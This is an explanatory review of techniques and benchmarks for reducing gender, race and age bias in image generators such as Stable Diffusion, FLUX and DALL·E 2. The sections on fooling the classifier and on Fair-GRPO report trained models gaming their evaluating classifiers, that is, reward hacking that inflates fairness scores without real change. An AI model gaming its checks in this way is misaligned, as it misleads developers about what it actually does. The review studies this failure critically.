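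The effect was weaker when prompts didn't follow the training template. On 40 captions from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the jointly treated model reduced gender bias from 0.60 to 0.32 and race bias only from 0.39 to 0.30. For a prompt asking for a painting of a woman, it drew more Asian women than before but not more Black or Indian women. Training on a wider range of prompts reduced race bias from 0.37 to 0.19 on a different set of captions, but it also seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

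Success in one setting is poor evidence for another in general. Shen and colleagues tested an older method that removes gender-related directions from the encoded prompt. With the same prompt template, it reduced gender bias from 0.67 to 0.49 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and raised it from 0.67 to 0.99 in version 1.5. (A fine-tuned model's balance can also drift when a user changes the guidance scale.)

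### The attributes without a target

Fine-tuning for gender alone left race bias unchanged, and fine-tuning for race alone left gender slightly more skewed than before, as one would expect from a loss that contains only one attribute. More worryingly, fine-tuning for both gender and race reduced the share of people who looked about 40 or older from 20.2% to 14.7%, although the training did not target younger people. Across all occupations combined, the entropy of the two age groups fell from 0.73 bits to 0.60.

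Group balance improved for gender and race, but the pictures became less varied in age. This may be because the model draws women, or people from previously underrepresented groups, as younger than the men they replaced. Shen and colleagues don't break age down by gender and race, so this is only a guess.

They then added an age target of 75% young and 25% old. The model drew 24.8% of people as old and kept its other gains. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, because otherwise the model could have met all three targets by drawing young White women and old Black men, which would have introduced a new stereotype.

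This method is hard to extend to many attributes. Two genders, four racial groups and two age groups make 16 combinations, so the training batches of 40 pictures averaged 2.5 pictures per combination. Adding disability, body type or dress would require another classifier for each and multiply the number of combinations.

The age target also made occupations more alike. The original model drew every senator as old. Across occupations, the share of older people had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points before fine-tuning and 9 afterwards. That is an improvement for librarians or accountants, but the target was for three in four people to be under 40, and few real senates are that young. The method can aim at any distribution, but Shen and colleagues chose the same one for every occupation.

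### Fooling the classifier

Fine-tuning both the text encoder and the image network gave the lowest bias score, 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the image network alone and 0.23 for the text encoder alone. But fine-tuning the image network sometimes gave faces an unnatural skin texture. It also produced pictures that the classifier labelled as one gender but that looked like the other to the paper's lead author. The model had learned to make small changes that shifted the classifier's output without changing the person's apparent gender.

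The similarity scores fit this explanation. Pictures had a CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.90 when the image network was fine-tuned, compared with 0.77 when the text encoder was. The higher score may partly mean that people who should have changed gender hadn't visibly done so, although high similarity usually counts in a method's favour. Shen and colleagues show examples but don't give a rate, so it is unclear how much of the improvement to 0.22 was real. They recommend fine-tuning the parts that process language, which makes it harder for the model to adjust individual pixels.

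The test classifiers differed from those used in training, but they still failed to catch some of the misleading pictures. A separate classifier is therefore a useful precaution, but people still need to look at the pictures.

### Reinforcement learning

More recent work replaces the exact or adjusted gradient with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called Fair-GRPO. It avoids the exploding gradient because it works with the probability of each generation step and doesn't trace every step's effect through to the finished picture.

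For each prompt, the model makes N = 20 pictures and a classifier counts the number Nₖ in each group k. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, each picture in group k gets the reward

r = ln((N − Nₖ) / Nₖ)

In the earlier batch of eight men and two women, each image of a woman would get a reward of +1.39 and each image of a man −1.39. In an even batch, every image gets zero. For attributes with more than two groups, Chen and colleagues subtract the average so that an even split also gives zero. They add the rewards for gender, age and race, and penalise the model for moving too far from its original predictions. Unlike the matching rule of Shen and colleagues, this reward doesn't pick out the men who would be easiest to change.

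Chen and colleagues measure balance as entropy divided by its maximum, so 1 means an even split. On neutral portrait prompts, Fair-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 0.81 to 0.95 for gender, from 0.61 to 0.74 for age and from 0.61 to 0.90 for race. It also raised the scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model with a different architecture, from 0.50 to 0.62 for age and from 0.81 to 0.89 for race. Gender was almost even in that model from the start.

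Scores on neutral prompts can be misleading, though. HoloFair, the benchmark in the same paper, also includes prompts that use one of nine descriptions of people, such as "successful" or "aggressive". Of eight generators, SDXL had the best combined score on neutral prompts, 0.82, but its score on the descriptions that caused the most skew, 0.29, was close to the worst.

Fair-GRPO's headline result is a 30% rise in the combined score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but its results on these descriptions are more mixed. Race became more balanced for all nine, while gender became less balanced for three and age for five. For "a professional person", the gender score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, which means the more common gender's share of the pictures rose from about 73% to about 79%. For "successful", that share rose from 92% to between 94% and 95%. Gender balance improved most for "aggressive",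 where nearly every picture had shown the same gender and about 9% showed the other after fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues checked for reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers intended. They found that the benchmark score rose along with the reward during training. But the same classifiers produce both numbers, so both would also rise if the model had learned to fool the classifiers, as in the experiment with the image network. This check therefore can't rule out the failure that matters most. The classifiers were 98% accurate for gender on ordinary generated portraits, but that can't rule it out either, because those portraits came from models that hadn't been trained against the classifiers.

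Fair-GRPO also rewards each attribute separately. A batch in which all the young people are women and all the elderly people are men can earn the same rewards for gender and age as a batch with women and men of every age. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rewarding combinations in future work.

The newer model's FID, a measure of image quality, fell from 143 to 135 (lower is better). Some or all of this improvement may come from a more even mix of people rather than better images, because the reference photographs came largely from collections chosen for demographic balance.

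### When the background changes with the person

None of these scores would detect a model that changed people's surroundings along with their race. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, found this problem with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Two earlier debiasing methods produced more Black and Indian men, as intended, but also introduced a new stereotype by showing some groups with poorer or more run-down homes.

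Park and colleagues' own method, entanglement-free attention, is designed to change only the person in the picture. Cross-attention, the part of a generator that connects text and picture, weights the words of the prompt differently in each region of the picture. Park and colleagues add an extra entry, such as "female", and train a small network to set its weight in each region, leaving the original generator unchanged.

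The small network is trained on 2,000 generated pictures for each group, in which another program has outlined the people. When the prompt names the right group, any weight on the extra entry counts as an error. When the picture shows a woman but the prompt says "male", the network has to help restore the woman, and any weight outside her outline counts as an error. To make a new picture, the system chooses a group at random, with equal probabilities, and no longer needs an outline.

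On 36 occupations, this reduced gender bias from 0.71 to 0.06. With two groups, Park and colleagues' measure gives the same number as Shen and colleagues', so 0.06 means that 53% of the pictures showed the more common gender. A perfectly balanced generator would score about the same by chance with 160 pictures per occupation. In the same test, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model still scored 0.48, which means that 74% of its pictures showed the more common gender. This is probably partly because the prompts and the classifier differed from those in the model's original evaluation, and it is further evidence that the model's balance transfers poorly.

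The surroundings also changed much less. Outside the outline of the person, the squared difference from the original picture was roughly a tenth of what Shen and colleagues' method produced. Park and colleagues also ran 14,926 prompts for scenes without people, which a debiasing method should ideally leave unchanged. The FID relative to the original model's outputs was 0.23 for the gender version of their method, 1.92 for Shen and colleagues' method and 15.78 for another method, Interpret Diffusion, which noticeably altered these pictures.

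This is good evidence that the method adds little distortion, but not that it adds variety beyond the groups it balances. Each picture is compared with its original, and the set keeps whatever variety it had. If the original model shows every carpenter in the same workshop and pose, the new pictures of women and men will mostly have that workshop and pose too.

### Faces that look alike

Preserving a model's existing variety is not enough if its pictures of some groups hardly vary. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) measured how much SDXL's faces vary within racial groups. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of six groups and used a face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers. They then calculated each face's average cosine similarity to the others in its group, where 1 means that two lists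 point in the same direction.

White faces resembled each other least. Middle Eastern faces resembled each other most, with an average similarity of 0.61, and in a small sample all the men had beards and brown skin. The differences between groups could partly come from the face network, which learned mostly from pictures of celebrities and may be better at telling faces apart in some groups than in others. This matters less when comparing the same group before and after treatment.

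AlDahoul and colleagues built two separate models, one of which, SDXL-Inc, is meant to balance the groups shown. It has 12 small sets of fine-tuned weights, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders, and picks a set at random for each picture. This brought the gender split close to 50% for all 32 professions tested, but race was less even. For doctors, a classifier labelled 28% of the pictures as Middle Eastern and 6% as Latino, when each group should have had 17%. Together the two groups made up about a third of the pictures, as intended, so many pictures meant to show Latino people probably looked Middle Eastern, at least to the classifier, which finds these two groups the hardest to identify.

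SDXL-Inc was trained on pictures generated by SDXL itself, so there is little reason to expect it to produce more varied faces within each group. To increase that variety, AlDahoul and colleagues made SDXL-Div by fine-tuning SDXL on about 16,000 real Flickr photographs, with captions that named the person's apparent race. The average similarity between faces fell in every group, from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino ones.

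If every pair of faces were equally similar, ten Middle Eastern faces would count as about 4.1 distinct faces on the Vendi score before the treatment and 6.4 after it. This is a gain in within-group diversity, but only in faces, since the measure leaves out clothes, setting and pose. AlDahoul and colleagues report balance only for SDXL-Inc and similarity only for SDXL-Div, so they don't show that one model can achieve both balance and within-group diversity.

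### Effects on viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether such pictures affect what people believe, in four preregistered survey experiments with US residents. Participants looked at six generated pictures, described the person in each, and then estimated a percentage, such as the percentage of Middle Eastern men who have beards. In that survey, some participants saw six bearded men from SDXL, and others saw men with varying facial hair from SDXL-Div. A comparison group answered without seeing any pictures.

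In all four surveys, people who saw the more varied pictures gave lower estimates than the comparison group, whether they were estimating the share of White people in certain professions, the share of men in others, the share of Middle Eastern men with beards or the share of Middle Eastern women with head coverings. The unmodified model's pictures raised the estimates in every survey except the one about White people, where the difference was not significant. Whether the researchers said the pictures came from AI or from an artist made no significant difference.

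Participants gave their estimates immediately after describing the feature in question, which probably made the effect larger, and the surveys don't show whether it lasts. AlDahoul and colleagues also treat a lower estimate as less biased, which is right only if people's estimates were too high to begin with.

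## Steering an image model while it generates

Developers can also push each picture towards a chosen group while the generator is making it, without changing the generator's weights. *Fair Diffusion* (2023, journal version 2025), by Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, does this for known occupations. When a prompt mentions one of them, the program picks a gender at random and pushes the picture towards it. For firefighters, it pushes about half the pictures towards a woman and the rest towards a man. Developers can change the target distribution by changing the odds.

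The extra push competes with ordinary guidance, which pushes every picture towards the prompt. Kim and colleagues ran Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at five guidance scales. As the scale rose, the push towards the prompt overpowered the push towards the assigned gender, and the share of women moved away from its target. On average, the highest and lowest shares were 10.2 percentage points apart. Another method, Weak Guidance, adds the assigned gender to the encoded prompt. It failed at low scales instead, because its gender signal weakens along with the guidance.

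### Why the mix of people changes with the guidance scale

Because guidance trades variety for fit to the prompt, a model that associates mechanics with men may draw even fewer women as the scale rises. To separate this effect from the skew already in the model, Kim and colleagues split the total bias at guidance scale w into two parts:

Biasʷ(a | y) = [Qʷ(a | y) − Qʳᵉᶠ(a | y)] + [Qʳᵉᶠ(a | y) − T(a | y)]

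As before, Q is the share of group a among the outputs for prompt y, and T is the target share. The first bracket is the guidance bias, the change in the share when the user moves away from a reference scale. The second is the model bias, the difference between the share at the reference scale and the target. The reference scale for an ordinary model is no guidance, which Kim and colleagues count as a scale of 1. For a debiased model, it is the scale its developers used for debiasing. If 50% of a model's images show women at the reference scale and 40% do at a higher scale, and the target is 50%, the model bias is zero and the guidance bias is −10 percentage points.

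In effect, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture x by a factor f(x), raised to a power that grows with the scale:

pʷ(x | y) ∝ p(x | y) · f(x)^(w − 1)

The factor f is the picture's likelihood under the prompt divided by its likelihood under an empty prompt. Suppose f is 20% higher for pictures of men than for pictures of women. A model that draws equal numbers of men and women without guidance would draw 57% men at a guidance scale of 2.5 and 77% at 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

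This is why the shares drift in debiased models too. Fine-tuning offsets the effect of f at one scale, so the shares come out right there. At another scale, the effect of f is different and the same offset no longer cancels it. Kim and colleagues prove that the shares would stay constant if f had the same distribution in every group. The proof covers the distribution that guidance is meant to produce, and they extend it to the pictures a model produces only in a simplified mathematical setting.

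The comparison with an empty prompt also explains why stronger guidance shifts evenly split occupations towards men in two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Both appear to lean towards women when the prompt is empty, so a prompt has to produce more than about 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3, or 63% in FLUX.2, before stronger guidance tends to add women rather than remove them. In FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2% of tests with mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% of tests with mostly female ones.

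### How much StayFair repairs

Kim and colleagues' method, StayFair, shifts the encoded empty prompt towards men or women. For each user prompt, a search finds the shift that makes the share of women roughly equal at the lowest and highest scales. The researchers tested it on 33 occupations.

The drift was large even after debiasing. In the fine-tuned model of Shen and colleagues, the share of women varied by an average of 19.3 percentage points between scales of 2.5 and 12.5. StayFair cut this range to 9.4 points. It also cut the range from 13.2 points to 7.6 in a model debiased with UCE, which edits the layers that connect text and picture, and from 15.9 to 8.4 in ordinary FLUX.2.

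However, keeping a skew steady does not remove it. At the worst scale for each occupation, the share of women in FLUX.2's pictures was on average 44.3 points away from half. With StayFair it was still 36.0 points away, so about 86% of the pictures showed the same gender. For the fine-tuned model, the average distance from half hardly changed (14.1 points before and 13.8 after).

Fine-tuning at randomly chosen scales, which seems simpler, worked less well. It reduced the fine-tuned model's range only to 12.0 points, and the average distance from half rose to 16.5. StayFair has a practical drawback, since its search has to generate many pictures for every new prompt. A version that estimates the shift from only ten pictures reduced the range on Stable Diffusion 3 from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

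Scores for image quality and fit to the prompt were about the same with StayFair as without it. Kim and colleagues did not measure how much the pictures within each group varied, so their results for these generators cover only group balance.

### Two pushes in Debias Anything

Pushing a model towards a group is a form of guidance, so it can also make pictures more alike. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) combines a fairness push with a diversity push to prevent this. The user describes the groups with phrases such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and the method needs no labelled pictures.

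To steer a picture towards one group, the program has to predict which group the picture will show while it is still mostly noise. An image-text encoder can compare finished pictures with sentences, but it wasn't trained on noisy pictures. One workaround is to remove all the noise in a single step and run the encoder on the result. Early in generation, though, that result is a blurred average of many possible pictures.

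d'Audiffret and colleagues instead train a small network, the adapter. In training, the program adds noise to a picture and runs the generator on it. The adapter reads the generator's internal signals and learns to predict the embedding (the list of numbers) that the encoder gives the original clean picture. One adapter serves every attribute. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, training took 11 hours on one graphics processor, after another 6.2 hours to generate the training pictures.

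The adapter helps most with rare attributes. In a model of celebrity portraits where about 7% of people wore glasses, steering through the adapter at its strongest setting reduced the discrepancy between the outputs and an even split from 0.614 to 0.156. Steering based on the blurred pictures never reduced it below 0.489. The two methods worked about equally well for gender, which was nearly balanced before steering.

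The pairs of sentences supply the direction of the push. If E(t₊) and E(t₋) are the embeddings of the two sentences, and m(x) is the adapter's prediction for noisy picture x, then

Δ = (E(t₊) − E(t₋)) / ‖E(t₊) − E(t₋)‖ and S(x) = m(x) · Δ

Subtracting one embedding from the other removes what the sentences have in common and leaves the difference, which here is gender. The score S rises as the picture moves towards t₊. For attributes with more than two groups, the program compares a sentence for each group with a neutral one, such as "a photo of a person".

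At each step, the program then assigns each picture in the batch to a group. With two groups and an even target, it ranks the pictures by S and assigns the top half to t₊ and the bottom half to t₋. With more groups, it finds the assignment that fills every quota with the highest total score. Like the matching rule of Shen and colleagues, this tends to change the pictures that are easiest to change, but here the quotas are fixed and allow no chance variation. The quotas apply to batches of 50 or 100 pictures, so a service that makes one picture at a time would have to coordinate the assignments across requests.

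For the diversity push, the program takes the generator's current estimate of the clean picture, adds noise again and lets the generator remove it. This tends to pull a picture towards what the model usually draws. A typical picture hardly changes, while an unusual one changes a lot. The diversity term measures the change in the adapter's embeddings:

f_div(x) = 1 − m(x) · m(x′)

where x′ is the picture after the new noise. The program adds both pushes to the generator's estimate of the clean picture, D(x):

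D̃(x) = D(x) + σ² ∇[w_fair · f_fair + w_div · f_div]

Here σ is the noise level, f_fair is the sum of the scores for the assigned groups, and the two weights w set how strongly each term changes the picture. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of the change. f_div gives unusual pictures a higher score, but it scores each picture separately, so they could all be unusual in the same way.

### Six faces

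An example in the paper shows that the fairness push can balance gender but make poses less varied. Without it, a model trained on celebrity portraits generated six women. Two of the pictures had visible flaws, one woman was looking away from the camera, and another was turning her head. With the fairness push and the same starting noise, three of the women became men and the faces became sharper, but all six faced the camera from the centre of the picture.

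By the measures of group balance this is a complete success, even though the poses became less varied.

When d'Audiffret and colleagues added the diversity push, one of the women looked older, and one of the men now had a moustache and his head turned away. This restored some of the variety, but the six pictures were chosen as an illustration and can't show how often this happens.

### Discrepancy and FID

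On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, the fairness push lowered the gender discrepancy from 0.257 to 0.008. The more common gender's share fell from about 68% to just over 50%. The discrepancy fell from 0.666 to 0.065 for glasses and from 0.606 to 0.008 for race, which was limited to White and Black. Each result comes from 10,000 pictures. For gender and glasses, the researchers corrected for classifier errors with the method of Teo and colleagues.

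FID also improved for gender, from 54.9 to 50.7, and to 50.0 with the diversity push. But the reference photographs were balanced on the attribute being tested, so better balance alone lowers FID. Adding the diversity push barely changed FID for race (58.2 to 58.0) and left it at 59.8 for glasses. The CelebA-HQ comparison has no Vendi scores, so evidence for more varied pictures must come from another test.

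Near-perfect balance can also come with lower image quality. Score Guidance, an earlier method that steers with example photographs, reached an even lower gender discrepancy of 0.001, but its FID was 64.7, worse than the original model's. d'Audiffret and colleagues ran every method in this comparison themselves, and their results for Score Guidance differ from the published ones, possibly because the reference photographs differed.

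The comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 covers six other methods and uses the prompt "A face of a ..." with the occupations doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist. Latent editing, latent direction and Balancing Act work with the generator's internal signals, while Shen and colleagues fine-tune the model. DiffLens and ICM use labelled pictures to find the parts of the network that carry an attribute. Each cell gives the discrepancy followed by FID, and lower is better for both.

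| Method | Gender | Age | Race | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 / 120.1 | 0.752 / 120.1 | 0.558 / 120.1 | DiffLens paper |
| Latent editing | 0.408 / 166.1 | 0.682 / 200.9 | 0.524 / 153.1 | DiffLens paper |
| Balancing Act | 0.222 / 151.7 | 0.506 / 147.7 | 0.544 / 126.9 | DiffLens paper |
| Latent direction | 0.305 / 129.4 | 0.052 / 113.8 | 0.175 / 128.3 | DiffLens paper |
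| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.050 / 161.5 | 0.746 / 161.5 | 0.198 / 161.5 | DiffLens paper |
| DiffLens | 0.046 / 112.8 | 0.049 / 99.2 | 0.401 / 119.9 | DiffLens paper |
| ICM | 0.087 / 122.1 | 0.133 / 114.9 | 0.266 / 116.9 | ICM paper |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 / 113.8 | 0.206 / 110.6 | 0.195 / 114.7 | Own run |

Only the last row is a new result. D'Audiffret and colleagues took the other rows from the two earlier papers, after checking that they could closely reproduce the numbers for the original model.

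Debias Anything was the only method to get below 0.21 on all three attributes, but several others did better on one or two. The fine-tuned model almost eliminated the gender discrepancy, a much better result than in the test by Park and colleagues. But its FID of 161.5 was far worse than the original model's 120.1, so its faces were less like the real photographs in the reference set, whether in realism, variety or both.

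The average of 0.200 for gender hides large differences between occupations. With Debias Anything, women made up 51% of doctors and 57% of firefighters, but 71% of nurses and 77% of receptionists. d'Audiffret and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a slightly older Stable Diffusion drew almost only women as nurses and receptionists. Steering can make rare pictures more common, but it works poorly for pictures that the model hardly ever makes.

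The classifier sorted people into under 20, 20 to 59, and 60 or over, and the target was a third of the pictures in each group. This target is strange, because a perfect score would require a third of the doctors to look like children or teenagers. A low age discrepancy therefore shows how well the method can steer the images toward a target, not whether the mix of people is sensible.

The discrepancies in this table are also calculated from the classifier's average probabilities, not from counts of people. If the classifier gives every face a 50% chance of being a woman, the gender discrepancy is zero, just as it is for equal numbers of clearly recognisable women and men. Some of any method's improvement could therefore come from ambiguous faces.

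### The Vendi scores

d'Audiffret and colleagues measured overall output diversity on a third model, which makes small celebrity portraits. With only the fairness push towards an even split between people with and without glasses, the Vendi score was 6.62. The diversity push described above raised it to 6.91. A variant, which compares the adapter's prediction with the encoder's reading of the blurred picture, raised it to 7.03.

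These gains of 4% and 6% are modest but were consistent over five runs of 5,000 pictures. Better balance probably accounts for little of the increase to 6.91, because the share of people with glasses rose only from about 28% to 30%. The pictures also moved further from real photographs, with FID rising from 11.5 to 12.4 with the main diversity push and to 12.7 with the variant.

The paper says that the diversity push restores variety that the fairness push took away. Checking this would require the unguided model's Vendi score under the same conditions, which the paper does not give. Its only unguided score is 5.94, from an earlier run of 1,000 pictures. We can't safely compare that with the score of 6.62 for the fairness push, partly because Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of pictures. Still, the unguided score is lower, so the published scores don't show that the fairness push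 reduced variety. The fairness push may well have made poses more alike while the larger number of people with glasses raised the overall score.

The scores also pool women and men, with and without glasses, so we can't tell whether diversity improved within each group. The strongest push towards glasses also made the gender balance worse. It raised the gender discrepancy from 0.096 to 0.343, which means the more common gender's share rose from about 57% to 74%.

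### Raising variety alone

If a lack of variety causes some of the bias, making pictures more varied might reduce it without any reference to groups. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this in *MineTheGap*, using CADS, a sampler that weakens the prompt's influence on the picture early in generation and strengthens it later. For each of 45 random prompts, they made 15 pictures with CADS and 15 without, from the same starting noise.

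Their bias score compares the pictures with 15 versions of the prompt, each made more specific by a language model. The program uses CLIP to find the best-matching picture for each version and the best-matching version for each picture. The score is high if nearly every version and nearly every picture has a good match. A higher score means less bias.

CADS raised the average score for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The improvement was less clear for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where CADS also changed the content of the pictures less. In a related test on three versions of Stable Diffusion, stronger guidance led to worse scores, as one would expect if guidance narrows the range of pictures.

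This is weak evidence about demographic bias, though. The score measures how well the pictures cover the possible meanings of a prompt, so it can improve when a dog appears on a beach instead of on grass. For "A photo of a doctor", the paper lists 15 versions, of which one specifies a man, one specifies a woman, and none mentions race or age. The score also uses only the fourth-lowest match, so a model can miss three versions, including the female doctor, without penalty. Cohen and colleagues ran the test to check their score against a sampler already known to increase variety, and they did not count the people in each demographic group.

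Debias Anything comes closer to answering the question, because d'Audiffret and colleagues measured group shares before and after adding the diversity push. In the small-portrait model, the gender discrepancy fell from 0.031 to 0.006, which means the more common gender's share fell from about 52% to just over 50%. The discrepancy for glasses fell only from 0.304 to 0.288. Three other ways of favouring unusual pictures also lowered both discrepancies, even though none used information about groups.

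Extra variety can improve balance a little, perhaps because pictures of people from a rare group are among the model's unusual outputs. But the fairness push was already active in these tests and accounted for most of the improvement. The diversity push removed most of a very small remaining imbalance and hardly affected a large one. These results give little reason to expect variety alone to balance pictures of an occupation when nearly everyone shown has the same gender.

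### Newer generators

Newer image generators do not necessarily produce more varied images. On the prompts that Cohen and colleagues' search found to be most biased, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the best average score of the four models tested, followed by versions 2.1 and 3. FLUX.1 Schnell, which is also one of the newer models, had the worst.

Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use transformers that process text and image together, so each can influence the other in every layer. Many older steering methods rely on parts these models lack, such as separate layers that feed text into the image. Methods for the newer models therefore either change the encoded prompt or shift the transformer's internal activations.

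Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, take the first route with Stable Diffusion 3. They encode prompts that mention different groups, such as "a lady playing computer", and find the directions in the encoding that separate the groups. They then remove those directions from the encoded user prompt while keeping as much of the rest as possible. Removal alone can produce blended faces, such as a man who looks feminine, so the program adds back a random amount of a group direction. Fu and colleagues report fairer results, but moderately worse image quality and fit to the prompt.

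In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the text is not enough. They generated pictures from pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, using the same starting noise for both. They then copied the signals of one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how much closer this brought the second picture to the first. Only a few layers had a strong effect. In FLUX.1-dev, these were layers 2, 18, 26 and 54.

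FairFlow learns a direction for each of these layers and adds it to the picture's signals, but only early in generation, which should protect details that form later. Chen and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 3, the internal representation of a neutral prompt soon moved towards that of a prompt naming the stereotyped group. They think the emerging picture influences the prompt's representation, which then reinforces the stereotype in the picture. In their comparison on FLUX.1-dev, FairFlow gave a more even mix of people than Fair Diffusion or FairImagen.

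Sambandham and Schön (2026) show in *Embedding Arithmetic* that a text-side method can still work very well for single portraits. To get a direction for "female", they subtract the encoding of "doctor" from that of "female doctor", do the same for nine other occupations, and average the results. For each new picture, the program picks a direction at random and adds it to the encoded prompt, at a strength set by a separate number. Their table contains 14 directions, for two genders, four racial groups and the eight combinations.

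They tested four occupations, with 100 pictures each. Mechanics were among the ten occupations used to find the directions, but firefighters, flight attendants and nurses were not. The results for FLUX.1-dev below are entropies divided by their maximum, so 1 means an even split. Each cell gives gender, then race.

| Occupation | Original model | Gender directions only | Combined directions |
|---|---|---|---|
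| Firefighter | 0.50 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.99 / 0.82 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.99 / 0.22 | 0.99 / 0.79 |
| Nurse | 0.00 / 0.21 | 0.95 / 0.23 | 0.68 / 0.80 |

Directions for gender alone left race very uneven, and made it more uneven for firefighters. The combined directions improved both, except for gender among nurses. Their score of 0.68 corresponds to about 18% men, compared with about 37% when the program changed only gender. The fixed strength of 1.25 may have been too low for nurses. In a separate test, pictures of nurses did not change to men until a strength of about 1.5, while pictures of carpenters changed to women at about 0.75. At strengths above 3, the pictures stopped looking like the occupation.

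Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large showed a similar pattern. With the combined directions, gender entropy for mechanics rose from 0 to 0.99 and race entropy from 0.14 to 0.96. Other networks' average confidence that the pictures showed mechanics fell from 0.69 to 0.61.

None of these numbers measures how much the pictures within each group differ. Sambandham and Schön designed the method to preserve the original background, layout and style. Like Park and colleagues' method, it therefore probably adds little variety within each group. The program also applies one direction to the whole picture, so for "a team of doctors" it could make everyone the same gender and race.

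## Adding descriptions of people to prompts: DALL·E since 2022

A company can also vary the people in a generator's pictures without changing the generator, by adding words such as "Black" or "woman" to users' prompts. OpenAI appears to have started doing this with DALL·E 2 in July 2022. It announced a technique that it applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. The technique was meant to make the images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

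That figure is a ratio, and OpenAI didn't publish the two percentages behind it. A 12-fold rise could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. Because the later percentage can't exceed 100, at most about 8% of users' answers can have been positive before the change.

It also measures users' impressions. A user might reasonably say that nine white men and one Black woman include people of diverse backgrounds, though that mix is nothing like the world's population. The announcement doesn't give the number of users, the question they answered, the prompts or the target shares, and it doesn't explain what the technique did.

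Users used unfinished sentences to work out that DALL·E 2 was adding descriptions of people to their prompts. In tests described in a 2022 New Scientist report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". When he asked for pixel art of a person with such a sign, he got a woman and the word "FEMALE". The obvious explanation is that the system had added a word to the end of each prompt, and the generator used it as the text for the sign.

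This is convincing evidence that the system added words to some prompts. It can't show which words were on the list or how often the system used each one, so we can't tell whether the odds matched the stated aim.

### Outside tests of DALL·E 2

The first outside results were fairly encouraging for occupations. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) found in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that DALL·E's pictures of people at work showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. They credited OpenAI's safeguards but noted that the company had not fully disclosed how these worked.

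Other stereotypes remained. An African man's house looked simpler and more worn-down than an American man's. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else. This problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde". Images of happy couples and happy families always appeared to show a man and a woman. These examples were selected from the first page of results, so they don't show how common each problem was.

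The technique would miss most of them. "An African man" already describes the person's origin and gender, so the prompt probably wouldn't trigger any additions. Even if it did, adding a word for race or gender would not correct how the house is depicted.

Two larger audits found much less variety, even for occupations. Luccioni and colleagues began their project in early 2023, so they made their DALL·E 2 pictures after OpenAI had introduced the technique. They generated 2,040 pictures from 68 combinations of words for gender and ethnicity, and sorted them into clusters by appearance. They then asked for portraits of people in 146 professions, without naming a gender or ethnicity, and matched each portrait to a cluster. The entropy of the portraits across 12 clusters can be at most 3.58 bits.

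| System | Entropy when prompts name gender and ethnicity | Entropy for professions | Profession pictures in the most common cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.40 | 2.30 | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 3.43 | 1.86 | 58% |
| DALL·E 2 | 3.35 | 1.36 | 74% |

DALL·E 2's pictures of professions were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 2.6 clusters, compared with 4.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The most common cluster mainly contained looks that the systems had produced for prompts about men, and about white people or people of unstated ethnicity. More than 97% of DALL·E 2's pictures of chief executives and directors fell into that cluster. But the three systems' pictures were about equally varied when the prompt named a gender and an ethnicity, so DALL·E 2 could draw many kinds of people but rarely did so by default.

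Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, reported a similar skew. For the prompt "person", 70% of the people DALL·E 2 generated looked male and at least 70% looked white, while none looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. DALL·E 2 showed no Black people for 72% of the occupations they studied, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a technique that was supposed to vary the people in this kind of picture. Both audits used OpenAI's developer API, and the technique may have run only in the company's own app. It may also have changed or been weak. Luccioni and colleagues could not check whether it was active, so their results don't prove that adding words to prompts fails. Still, a developer who used the API in 2023 could get less variety from DALL·E 2 than from an open model with no such technique.

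### What an added word does

Naik and Nushi also tested this mechanism by writing descriptions of people into their own prompts, which mostly worked. With prompts such as "male childcare worker" or "female security guard", about 5% of DALL·E 2's pictures still showed the other gender. At least 9% of pictures for "black mail carrier" showed white people. Stable Diffusion's pictures failed to match the added words more often, and 60% of its pictures for "male administrative assistant" showed women.

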